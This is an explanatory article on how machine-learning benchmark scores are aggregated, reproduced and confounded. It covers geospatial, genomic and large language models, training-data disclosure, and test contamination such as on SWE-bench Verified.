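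$$w_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(r_{ik} < r_{jk})$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the rank of model $i$ on task $k$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In other words, it counts how often a model beats each of the others.

When models are ranked by win rate, adding another model can change the order of two already in the ranking. Zhang and Hardt give an example in which they compare models J, K and L on nine tasks and then add model M.

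| Tasks | Order without M | Order with M |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | J, K, L | J, K, M, L |
| Three tasks | K, L, J | K, M, L, J |
| Two tasks | L, J, K | L, J, K, M |

Without M, J and K tie with 10 wins each, and L has 7. Adding M gives K 9 more wins, because K beats M on all nine tasks, but gives J only 6, because M beats J on three. K now leads J by 19 wins to 16, although the order of J and K is the same on every task.

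This is an instance of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting. Applied to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models, it says that no ordinal method can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task always decides the final order.
- A model that beats another on every task also finishes above it.
- The final order of two models depends only on their own order on each task.
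- The method works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Win rates fail the third condition. A leaderboard that uses them can therefore reorder its top models when somebody submits a weak one.

Averaging scores avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how widely the scores vary on each task. Zhang and Hardt demonstrate this by replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones. Model $i$'s score on task $j$ becomes

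$$s'_{ij} = \alpha_j s_{ij} + (1 - \alpha_j)\, p_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of labels left alone and $p_j$ is the score that any model would get on random labels. The second term is the same for every model, so the noise shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on that task. In the five-task example, randomising half the labels on task 5 would cut the 8-point gap to 4 and put R ahead on mean score by 0.2 points. It has the same effect on the ranking as giving task 5 half as much weight.

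Zhang and Hardt searched for the noise that would change each benchmark's ranking the most. This noise reversed the order of 54 percent of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combined six quite different tasks, and 11 percent on GLUE, whose tasks are more alike. Across the cardinal benchmarks, the share of reversed pairs correlated at 0.96 with the amount of disagreement between tasks.

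These are worst cases, because the search could randomise nearly all the labels on some tasks, which almost removes those tasks from the average. When at least half the labels on every task had to stay unchanged, the search still reversed 13 percent of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is a lot for a change that affects only how much each task counts.

A benchmark with varied tasks covers more abilities, but its overall ranking depends more on how the tasks are weighted. Train-before-test reduces this problem by making model rankings more similar across tasks. Another solution is to stop relying on one total score. According to *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026), the satellite-image benchmark GEO-Bench-2 now compares models on groups of tasks, since no model was best on all of them.

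A third option is to choose the weights for a particular purpose. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each of about 21,000 Open LLM Leaderboard questions so that the total would match a ranking by helpfulness. On unseen models with at least 70 billion parameters, the unweighted total put 54 percent of model pairs in the same order as the helpfulness ranking, and the weighted total put 78 percent in the same order. The helpfulness ranking came from a reward model, a program trained to predict people's preferences. With a different reward model, the figures were 48 and 62 percent. These results are weak evidence about what real users prefer, but they show that equal weights can be a poor fit for a specific purpose.

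### An audit of 152 papers

The test procedure affects the scores themselves, before anyone combines them. The most detailed evidence comes from geospatial foundation models, which are trained on satellite and aerial images and then adapted to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025.

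The papers used 401 benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6 percent of all evaluations. Of the 143 papers with usable data, 50 (35 percent) used none of the ten most common benchmarks. This variety leaves few results that a reader can compare directly, though some of it is reasonable, since a radar model and an aerial-photograph model need different tests.

Training data varied just as much. Of 126 papers that named their pretraining datasets, 94 used a combination that no other paper used. The most common choice was to pretrain only on MillionAID, a collection of aerial images, which seven papers did. Comparing two of these models therefore usually mixes the effects of method and data.

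Corley and colleagues then looked for results that should have matched. They found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model, benchmark, metric and type of evaluation. The median difference between the highest and lowest scores was only 0.1 points, but the difference was at least 5 points in 47 cases and at least 10 in 18 of those.

That agreement may be less reassuring than it looks, because papers often repeat scores from other papers. Ten papers with the same score might reflect only one experiment. The audit can't show how often this happened, because papers rarely mark copied scores.

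The large differences are also uncertain, because language models extracted the data from the papers. Five human annotators checked a sample of 37 papers and agreed with 89 percent of the extracted entries. They agreed least about individual results, mostly because they classified the test procedure differently. Some of the 252 cases may therefore group tests that were not meant to be the same. But about a fifth of the differences were at least 5 points in major journals and conferences too, so the pattern isn't due to obscure papers.

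### Two scores for CROMA

One of the largest differences is between two published scores for CROMA, a model trained on radar and optical images. Both scores are the mean intersection over union (mIoU) on m-Cashew-Plantation, a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations. mIoU is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. The paper that introduced DOFA, another geospatial model, reports 30.1, and the paper on a third model, SatDiFuser, reports 62.2.

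To draw a map from a frozen model's features, researchers have to train a decoder, which assigns a class to each pixel. A decoder can be a single linear layer or a large network. The SatDiFuser paper used UPerNet, which has several layers. The papers don't describe their decoders and other settings fully enough to show whether these matched, so the audit doesn't treat the gap as a failed replication.

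The decoder is a plausible explanation, because the SatDiFuser paper also reports much higher scores for two other models on this benchmark.

| Model | Lowest published mIoU | mIoU in the SatDiFuser paper |
|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 | 62.2 |
| DOFA | 27.7 | 53.9 |
| Satlas | 25.1 | 49.1 |

All three scores roughly double, which suggests a difference in procedure that affects every model. In the SatDiFuser paper, CROMA leads DOFA by 8.3 points. Comparing CROMA's score from that paper with DOFA's lowest published score would increase the lead to 34.5 points, while comparing CROMA's lowest published score with DOFA's score from the SatDiFuser paper would put DOFA ahead by 23.8 points.

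Some differences in scores seem to have other causes. One paper reports scores for a ResNet-50 that match another paper's results for the smaller ResNet-18, so it is unclear which network produced them. GPT-4o scored 43.5 percent on a set of aerial images in one paper and 88.8 percent in another, without training on the set in either case. The papers don't establish whether both tests used the same prompts, images or version of the model.

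### Image size, normalisation and probes

Small details of image preparation can matter as much as the decoder. *Revisiting pre-trained remote sensing model benchmarks* (Corley, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labelled by type of land. EuroSAT images are 64 pixels wide, but the network had learned from images 224 pixels wide. Enlarging the EuroSAT images to 224 pixels raised the network's accuracy from 82 to 91 percent, although enlarging adds no information.

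They also varied normalisation, which rescales pixel values before the network processes them. With the larger images, a standard method for satellite data gave 66 percent, while rescaling each colour channel to the same mean and spread gave 91. So a new satellite model could appear to beat ImageNet pretraining by up to 25 points only because its developers prepared the images badly for the ImageNet model.

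Enlarging the images can help one method and hurt another. On So2Sat, a set of city images, it raised the ImageNet network's accuracy from 66 to 93 percent. But for one simple method that uses filters taken from the training images, accuracy fell from 71 to 52 percent. Using the same image size for every model can therefore be unfair.

The choice of classifier can also reverse a ranking. Corley and colleagues compared ImageNet pretraining with SeCo, a method that learns from satellite images taken in different seasons. They tested both with a linear probe and with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. The table shows accuracy on EuroSAT in percent.

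| Image width | Pretraining | Ten nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | SeCo | 84.1 | 93.1 |
| 64 pixels | ImageNet | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| 224 pixels | SeCo | 85.6 | 96.3 |
| 224 pixels | ImageNet | 90.6 | 93.1 |

At both image sizes, SeCo ranks first with the linear probe and ImageNet ranks first with nearest neighbours. A linear probe can give more weight to the useful features, whereas this nearest-neighbour classifier uses the features as they are. In a preprint of the same work, Corley, Dodhia and colleagues (2023) recommended nearest neighbours because a linear probe has more settings for researchers to vary. Having fewer settings makes nearest-neighbour results easier to reproduce, but a user who plans to train a classifier would learn more from the linear probe.

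Lehmann and colleagues found the same problem across 100 models. Switching from nearest neighbours to a linear probe raised scores by 15.3 points on average and changed the order of about a fifth of model pairs (Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.60). Using the normalisation from a model's pretraining instead of the dataset's own changed scores by up to 37.5 points.

### What a harness adds to a set of datasets

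Shared collections of geospatial datasets, such as GEO-Bench and PANGAEA, provide images, a fixed division into training and test sets, and some code. But each team typically writes or adapts its own training program, so two teams using the same collection can choose different learning rates, image crops or ways of averaging the metric over classes.

An evaluation harness is shared, versioned software that runs each test the same way on every model. Language-model researchers have used one, lm-evaluation-harness, for years. It gives each task definition a version number, so a reader can see whether two scores came from the same test. In their audit, Corley and colleagues argue that adding datasets can't fix inconsistent procedures.

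Lehmann and colleagues released such a harness for geospatial models in November 2026. Satellite sensors record many bands of light, and datasets store them in different orders and units. If a model is built to take red first but receives blue first, it will still run, treating blue as red. In the harness, each dataset has a list of its bands and each model has a specification of its required input, so the software can select and reorder the bands automatically. It then fits the same kind of probe or decoder to every model.

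A harness doesn't remove the first two choices. Across the 14 pixel-labelling datasets, DINOv3, trained on web images, ranks better on average (6.0) than the satellite model OlmoEarth v1.2 base (14.3). But OlmoEarth leads by 88.8 to 76.3 on flood mapping with multispectral images, which include light outside the visible range, while DINOv3 leads by 52.7 to 43.4 on LoveDA, a set of high-resolution land-cover images. A collection with more multispectral datasets would narrow the gap in mean rank and might reverse it.

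The harness's default settings can also favour some models. DEO Swin has a better mean rank than SwinV2-B when researchers freeze the models (7.4 against 11.5), but a worse one when they adapt the models by training a small number of added parameters. Shared software reveals this difference, but someone still has to decide which result to put first.

Even with the test procedure fixed, a leaderboard can look more precise than the data justify. Among the ten best classification models, the 95 percent confidence intervals of any two overlapped 73 percent of the time on a single dataset. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, especially when both were tested on the same images.

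### Six recommendations

The audit recommends that researchers:

1. Release model weights under a named licence, or explain what prevents it.
2. Report results on a shared core of benchmarks suited to the model's sensors and intended tasks.
3. Mark every baseline score as copied or rerun.
4. Report how much the main results vary between runs, with at least three repeats where they are affordable.
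5. Build one shared harness, maintained by a third party.
6. Use controlled comparisons to separate the effects of training data, architecture and algorithm.

Most of the other recommendations depend on the first, because outsiders need a copy of a model to retest it. Of the 152 papers, 39 percent released no weights.

The third is probably the easiest to adopt. A copied baseline keeps the image size, decoder and tuning of its original paper, which may differ from those used for the new model. A rerun baseline can use the same procedure as the new model, but its scores may be too low if the researchers spent less effort on tuning it. Corley and colleagues therefore want papers to give the source and procedure for copied scores, and the full configuration for rerun scores. If a rerun differs greatly from the published score, the paper should say so. These labels let a reader see when a paper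 has rerun only its own model and copied the scores for all the others, though they don't make the comparison fair.

*Earth Embeddings* (2026), which comes from outside the audit team, cites the audit and also calls for an independently maintained harness. It names TorchGeo-Bench as a recent proposal. The harness from Lehmann and colleagues is not yet as independent as the audit asks, since five of its seven authors also wrote the audit. Developers of competing models would have more reason to trust a tool they helped maintain.

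Only the sixth recommendation deals directly with different training data. Corley and colleagues write that "attributing gains requires controls, not identical pretraining data." A developer can train its best model on private images, as long as it supports any claim about a new architecture or algorithm with at least one comparison on a public dataset. That comparison can be much smaller than the main training run. If the developer claims only that the new dataset is better, it should keep the method fixed instead.

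This standard is sensible, because requiring everyone to use one corpus would prevent research on better data. It is also weaker than it may seem, because a gain in one small comparison may not carry over to the private corpus or the full-size model. The 2024 experiments on image size mainly varied how researchers prepared the test images, so they are better evidence for using a harness than for controlling pretraining, although the audit cites them to show that architecture and training data are confounded.

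### Overfitting and varied sensors

One objection is that a shared core of benchmarks would encourage developers to optimise for those benchmarks. This concern is reasonable because Apple's benchmark-targeted corpus raised scores on ten chosen tests and lowered them on others. Simply reusing a test set may be less harmful. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet-style datasets and of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, that found little overfitting from repeated use.

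The audit accepts this risk and proposes updating the core regularly and adding test data from new places and dates. Some updating is clearly necessary. Lehmann and colleagues left two well-known datasets out of their results because most models scored above 95 percent on them. The current use of 401 benchmarks doesn't prevent overfitting either, because developers can report the ones that suit their model, even if no one else has tested on them. A small shared core, with additional tests chosen by each developer, would make this selection easier to notice.

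Another objection is that satellite data are too varied for one standard. Models may use radar, ordinary colour images or dozens of spectral bands, at resolutions from less than a metre to 30 metres per pixel. Corley and colleagues reply that this variety can't explain why papers disagree about the same model on the same benchmark, as they do about CROMA. They are right, and this justifies a shared procedure for each benchmark, though not a single ranking of radar and aerial-photograph models. The audit proposes separate tracks for different kinds of data.

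A reproducible test can still be a poor guide to practical use. Test images taken close to training images can make a model look more accurate than it would be in a new region. Tellman reports in *The Benchmark-Reality Chasm for Geospatial Foundation Models in Flood Applications* that geospatial foundation models score slightly better on flood benchmarks than networks trained from scratch, but that the gains often don't carry over to real flood mapping. Emergency planners need continuous maps of thousands of square kilometres, often in haze or cloud. Anyone choosing a model for this work should test the leading candidates on whole maps from the region where it will be used.

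## Matched pairs and statistical adjustment among released models

Once researchers have run the same test on many released models, they can look for the causes of high scores without training anything new. One way is to compare matched pairs of released models, which differ in one ingredient and are otherwise as alike as possible. Another is to fit a regression to all the scores to estimate how much each recorded ingredient contributes when the others stay the same. Both methods take far less computing than a controlled comparison, but researchers can only use the models that developers happened to release.

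### Thirty-one pairs of genomic models

Genomic foundation models learn from DNA sequences, and biologists use them for tasks such as locating the regions that switch genes on. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested 40 of these models on the same 100 tasks in 13 categories. They fitted linear probes to the frozen models and scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Each category had equal weight in a model's average score. The best model scored 0.605, and the mean across models was 0.488.

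On the 13 tasks where the models differed most, models trained only on human DNA took 29 of the 39 bottom-three places and one of the 39 top-three places. But six of the 13 human-only models have 55 million parameters or fewer, and none of those six is a pure transformer, so their low scores could be due to their size or architecture rather than their training data.

Ledneva and colleagues therefore picked 31 matched pairs. Eleven pairs differ in architecture, 11 in tokenization and nine in pretraining data. The table shows the nine data pairs, in which both models have the same architecture type and tokenization type.

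| Model A | Model B | Data (A against B) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | GENA-LM | Many species, human | 0.014 |
| GENA-LM-T2T-Multi | GENA-LM | Many species, human | 0.025 |
| DNABERT-2 | GROVER | Many species, human | 0.019 |
| GENA-LM-T2T-Multi | GROVER | Many species, human | 0.030 |
| Omni-DNA-300M | GPT2-Gene-Multi-v2 | Many species, human | 0.071 |
| OmniNA-220M | GPT2-Gene-v1 | Many species, human | −0.051 |
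| Genomics-FM | DNABERT-S | Many species, microbes | 0.088 |
| NT-v2-100M-MS | DNABERT-S | Many species, microbes | 0.081 |
| GENERator-Eukaryote-3B | DNA-GPT-3B-M | Eukaryotic genes, many species | 0.063 |

The models trained on many species beat the human-only models by an average of only 0.018. Even if the six pairs were independent, that average would have a standard error of about 0.016, so the true difference could be zero. The pairs are not independent, because the first four combine the same four models, and any three of their differences determine the fourth.

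Training on many species may help more on some tasks than on others. On chromatin accessibility (how open a stretch of DNA is to the cell's machinery), the multi-species model scored higher in all six pairs, by 0.076 on average, but that category contains only one task.

The architecture pairs show larger differences. Transformers beat Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the sequence, by 0.119 to 0.149 in three pairs. These three results are not much better evidence than one, because all three pairs use the same Mamba model, eccDNAMamba, which its developers designed for circular DNA found outside the chromosomes.

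Encoders, which read a sequence in both directions, beat decoders, which read it in one direction, in all six pairs, by 0.002 to 0.127. The largest lead is over OmniNA-220M, a decoder also trained on written annotations, and the next largest is 0.047. OmniNA is also the multi-species model in the one pair where the model trained only on human data did better, so one weak model affects the conclusions about both architecture and data.

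No tokenization method was best overall. Models can split DNA into fixed-length chunks or into frequently occurring chunks of varying length. These two methods scored within 0.02 of each other in five pairs of encoders. Splitting DNA into single letters beat using frequent chunks by 0.033 and 0.038 in two comparisons, but both involved the same single-letter model, MutBERT, whose training also accounted for genetic variation between people.

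Small leads may also depend on the probe. For 11 of the models, Ledneva and colleagues varied how strongly they restrained the probe from fitting its training examples too closely. Across a 10,000-fold range of settings, the average score changed by 0.017 for GROVER and by 0.199 for another model, LucaOne. The models' order changed little between neighbouring settings, but a lead of 0.018 is about the size of GROVER's change and much smaller than LucaOne's.

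### What else differs within a pair

The two models in a pair may match in size but differ in how long they trained. For example, if both have 110 million parameters but one trained on 100 billion tokens and the other on 300 billion, the second used three times as much compute. GENEB's summary of the 40 models gives parameter counts but not training tokens, so readers can't check for this difference.

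Training objectives can also differ. DNABERT-S, the microbial model, learned partly by contrasting sequences from different species so that it could tell species apart, while most of the other encoders learned to fill in hidden tokens. DNABERT-S's low scores might therefore come from its microbial data, its objective or both, and a second pair that also uses DNABERT-S doesn't help separate the two effects.

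The comparison between eukaryotic genes and broader data has a similar problem. (Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants.) Ledneva and colleagues warn that their conclusion "rests on a single pair" and may reflect choices specific to the two models. One such choice was the training tasks. *DNAGPT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training its model to judge the order of a DNA sequence and to predict what share of its letters were G or C, in addition to the usual token prediction. Those extra tasks could partly explain GENERator's lead of 0.063.

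Broad labels can also make two corpora look more alike than they are. GENEB pairs DNA-GPT with GenomeOcean to compare tokenization because both trained on many species, but DNA-GPT's "multi-species" corpus consists of mammal DNA, while GenomeOcean's comes from environmental samples. GenomeOcean scored 0.032 higher, which may be due more to the training data than to tokenization. GENEB also lists Genomics-FM as using two kinds of tokenization in its summary table but treats it as using one in the pairs.

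The most convincing pair for comparing training data is probably GENA-LM and GENA-LM-T2T-Multi. Both have 110 million parameters and come from one developer. *A Review on the Applications of Transformer-based language models for Nucleotide Sequence* (2024) describes the GENA-LM models as a single suite with the same tokenization method and a 32,000-token vocabulary. The multi-species version scores 0.025 higher. That is a more believable estimate of the effect of training data than the 0.071 gap between Omni-DNA and GPT2-Gene, which come from different developers, but it still relies on one training run of each model.

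Some kinds of data have no matched pair of models. The plant models, the model trained on bacteria and similar organisms, and two models trained on measurements of gene activity all have unusual architectures or sizes. Ledneva and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet separate the effect of these models' training data from the effect of their design using the current models.

### A family's lead after two adjustments

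Regression can use models that have no close match. For example, a regression could compare the maths benchmark scores of two invented families of language models, Alder and Birch.

| Model | Compute (FLOPs) | Maths text in corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch small | $10^{21}$ | 5% | 31 |
| Birch medium | $10^{22}$ | 20% | 40 |
| Birch large | $10^{23}$ | 5% | 43 |
| Alder small | $10^{22}$ | 10% | 39 |
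| Alder medium | $10^{23}$ | 40% | 51 |
| Alder large | $10^{24}$ | 10% | 51 |

The Alder models average 47 and the Birch models 38, so Alder seems to be 9 points better. To adjust for compute and data, we can fit

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 m + \beta_3 A + \epsilon$$

where $s$ is the score, $C$ is the compute, $m$ is the percentage of maths text, $A$ is 1 for Alder and 0 for Birch, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the score that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is Alder's lead over a Birch model with the same compute and the same share of maths.

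| Included in the regression | Alder's estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Family only | 9 |
| Family and compute | 3 |
| Family, compute and maths text | 1 |

Within each family, scores rise by 6 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Alder's models typically used ten times as much compute as Birch's, which accounts for 6 points of the 9-point gap. Alder's corpora also average 20 percent maths text, compared with 10 percent for Birch's. Scores rise by 0.2 points with each extra percentage point of maths text, so this difference accounts for another 2 points.

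The remaining point might be due to Alder's training method, or to anything else missing from the table, such as better maths text. If Alder's developer had not published the maths percentages, there would have been no way to adjust the 3-point lead for them.

### Regressions that include compute but not data

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied the first of these adjustments to real models. They analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, using each model's compute, release period and developer. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, they converted each score $y$, adjusted for guessing, to log-odds, $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79.

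They also expressed each developer's advantage as an amount of compute. If $\nu$ is the developer's effect on the log-odds and $\beta$ is the effect of ten times the compute, the advantage is equivalent to multiplying compute by

$$M = 10^{\nu/\beta}.$$

For Microsoft, $\nu$ was 1.41, so $M$ was about 60, meaning that small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute to reach the same score. For DeepSeek, $M$ was 2.3.

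Like the 3-point lead in the invented example, these estimates adjust for compute but not for data. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets among the things that could give a developer an advantage. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, for instance, so its training data might explain much of the 60-fold figure. The regression shows that some developers get more from their compute, which matters for judging who is ahead, but it doesn't show that they have better algorithms.

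Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also let model families differ in efficiency. They applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families, and three combinations of scores accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The researchers treat these as measures of underlying capabilities, which depend on compute approximately as follows:

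$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

Here $S_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $C_m$ is its compute. $\theta_f$ measures how quickly family $f$ gains capability as compute grows, and $\nu_f$ sets the family's starting level. This line fitted well within each family for the main capability ($R^2$ above 0.9).

Because the capabilities are common to all families, a researcher can use them to forecast performance on a harder task without training a series of models. Ruan and colleagues used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks. Comparing training methods, unlike forecasting, requires knowing why one family is more efficient than another, which $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ can't show because they combine the effects of corpus, architecture and tuning.

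### Adding the design of the model and its data

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such differences by recording what went into each model. They studied 92 open base models with up to 110 billion parameters, nearly all released between 2019 and 2024. All are transformers that predict text from left to right.

For each model, they recorded architectural choices such as the number of attention heads, the type of position encoding and the activation function. They also recorded the number of training tokens and the shares of English, web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing in the training data. They then trained a program that combines many small decision trees to predict benchmark scores from these features, and tested it on models left out of its training.

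The extra features reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3 to 28 percent compared with using only model size and token count. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The baseline always predicts the median score.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
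| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, with five solved examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Size and tokens account for most of the reduction in error, especially on MMLU, where the other features remove only another half a point. Even that gain may be slightly overstated, because Liu and colleagues kept the features that most reduced the error and appear to have selected and tested them on the same 92 models. Their very small p-values come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds, so they show that the gain doesn't depend on how the sample was split, but not that it would hold for new models.

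Among the data variables, the share of code had the clearest effect. Models with more than about 20 to 25 percent code in their training data did better on HumanEval but worse on several language benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25 percent as a compromise. They also found that models that tended to produce web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects.

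To check the data effects, they trained new models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of one corpus. About 8 percent code was best for language tasks alone, and 15 to 25 percent was a good balance between language and code, which matched the regression results. The effect of web text was less clear. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as expected when the share of web text rose, but scores on a more sensitive measure were slightly better with 50 percent web text than with 30 percent. Each run used only 10 billion tokens, so these checks are encouraging but provide little evidence about large models.

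### Missing data and related models

Most developers don't publish full descriptions of their corpora. König and colleagues point out that the proportions in a data mixture alone can amount to thousands of numbers, far more than there are fully documented training runs. Analysts therefore have to simplify. For example, the category "web text" includes both carefully filtered and raw corpora, although the two can lead to very different scores.

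Liu and colleagues partly filled the gaps by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, which a language model then sorted into categories. To check the results against real training data, they examined models trained on three open corpora. The correlation between generated and real shares was 0.92 for web text, 0.68 for code and only 0.37 for books. These correlations are based on just three corpora, so it is uncertain how well the method works for others. A model's output could also depend on other parts of its training. An effect of "web-like text" on TruthfulQA is therefore not quite the same as an effect of web text in the corpus.

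Samples of released models also contain fewer independent cases than their size suggests. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 92 models belong to the Pythia family and 11 to CodeGen, a family of coding models from Salesforce. If the errors of $k$ related models have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

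independent models. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, the 17 Pythia models would count as about 1.2. They are still useful for measuring the effect of size, which varies within the family, but they add little evidence about the corpus they have in common.

The CodeGen models also account for several of the sample's code-heavy corpora, so some of the apparent effect of code could be due to something else about CodeGen. Related models can affect the prediction test too. Unless researchers keep model families together when they divide the sample, the program may predict one Pythia model's score after learning from a nearly identical one. Liu and colleagues don't mention keeping families together.

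In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 of the leaderboard entries come from only 211 base models, because people fine-tuned the same base models in many ways. Mertens and colleagues partly account for this by calculating standard errors that treat models from the same developer as related.

A regression can't adjust for variables it leaves out, so both methods still require exchangeability. Liu and colleagues, for example, didn't include release date among their features, although the earlier regression on 56 models showed how much it can matter.

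Finally, pooling families assumes that an ingredient has roughly the same effect in all of them. Mertens and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for compute. Among major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 for models below the median compute and by 0.47 for those above it. A developer effect of 0.7 would equal the effect of about 4 times the compute among the lower-compute models and about 31 times among the higher-compute ones. An analyst can estimate separate effects for each family, as Ruan and colleagues do, but this requires several models per family, and most families are small.

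### Choosing between a pair and a regression

A matched pair is stronger evidence than a regression when one developer made both models and deliberately changed a single ingredient. For example, eight sizes of the Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on the original corpus and one on a deduplicated version. The eight differences in score would show the effect of deduplication for that recipe, with nearly everything else held fixed. A regression across 92 models would have to estimate the same effect by comparing models from developers who also differ in many other ways.

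Matched pairs also require fewer assumptions about the shape of an effect. Two models with the same compute can be compared directly, without deciding whether scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A reader can also look up both models and see how they differ, as with DNA-GPT's extra training tasks. Doing this for every model in a regression is much harder.

A pair is weaker evidence when the models come from different developers, or when there is only one pair and the effect is small. After adjusting for compute, developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If these differences roughly follow a bell curve, two models from one developer would typically differ about eightfold in efficiency because of factors not included in the regression. A single pair matched only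 on developer, compute and date could easily show a large advantage for an ingredient that has no effect. Averaging over many models reduces this noise if enough of them are unrelated.

Regression is also the better choice when no close match exists, or when the question is about a quantity such as the share of code. Comparing a pair of models trained on 10 and 30 percent code can show which is better, but not whether 20 percent would beat both. For that question, it seems sensible to follow Liu and colleagues in using the released models to find a promising range, then training a few small models to test it.

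## Ranking models whose training data are undisclosed

The companies that make the leading commercial models rarely say what data they used, so outsiders can't retrain these models or search their training data for test questions. Outsiders usually can't fine-tune them on equal terms, because the companies keep the parameters private. These limits rule out controlled comparisons and mostly rule out train-before-test, and a regression can't adjust for data that nobody outside the company has seen. People still have to choose between these models, and governments want to know who is ahead, so both have to rely on scores.

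### What a score can support

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. In version 5, released in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57, both at maximum effort. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored 35, one point less than the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort, and cost about a tenth as much per task. A claim that one model is better than another should therefore specify the effort setting and the budget.

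A commercial product may also consist of more than one model. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it sent requests flagged by its safeguards, including some about biology and cybersecurity, to a less capable model. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an earlier version of the index scored Fable 5 with these fallbacks in place, as people would use it. A poor result in biology could therefore come from cautious safeguards rather than gaps in Fable 5's knowledge.

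In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 programming tasks, in its own test software. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored 46 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 42 percent. These scores can help a buyer with similar programming work, although the four-point lead is only about five tasks and might not hold on another set. The scores don't show that Anthropic has the better training method.

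### Overlap reports from developers

Developers can search their own training data for test questions even if nobody else can. In their paper on train-test overlap, Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should publish what they find whenever they report a score on a public test, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. The researchers checked the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. A developer passed if it had released its training data, or had published an overlap figure for its tests and clearly explained how it calculated the figure.

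Nine developers passed. Four had released their data, and the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer) had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test questions. The 21 that failed included Anthropic, which had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google, which gave too few details about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues wrote to the developers that failed, which led to new information about three more models.

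This standard was easy to meet because the researchers didn't judge the quality of a developer's method. GPT-4 met it despite its suspicious results on old and new Codeforces problems. A developer whose filter misses near copies can honestly report little overlap when there is a lot. Figures from different methods also aren't directly comparable. Even a perfect overlap report wouldn't reveal whether a developer had trained on the test task, for example by using a benchmark-targeted corpus like Apple's.

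Test makers can help developers find test questions in training data by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. A developer can then drop every document that contains the string. But copies of the questions elsewhere on the web often lack it, and the method works only if the developer is willing to filter.

The count of 30 developers is more than two years old. In a narrower check in August 2026, Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This suggests that disclosure is still unusual even among companies that give their models away. Testing has changed more than disclosure has, because evaluators have started to replace public questions with private ones.

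### SWE-bench Verified

One reason for the change is that a popular programming test draws its problems from public projects, so the original fixes can easily end up in a training corpus. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the test as 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of an issue reported on GitHub. It edits the code, and the evaluator runs unit tests (small automatic checks) to see whether the edit works.

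In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a test. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of the unit tests check for details missing from the problem description. Models that saw a problem during training are more likely to pass because they know those details.

Suppose the description asks for an error when a file is empty, but the unit test accepts only an error named EmptyInputError. A good programmer could easily pick another name and fail. A model that trained on the original fix would use the expected name and pass without being any better at programming.

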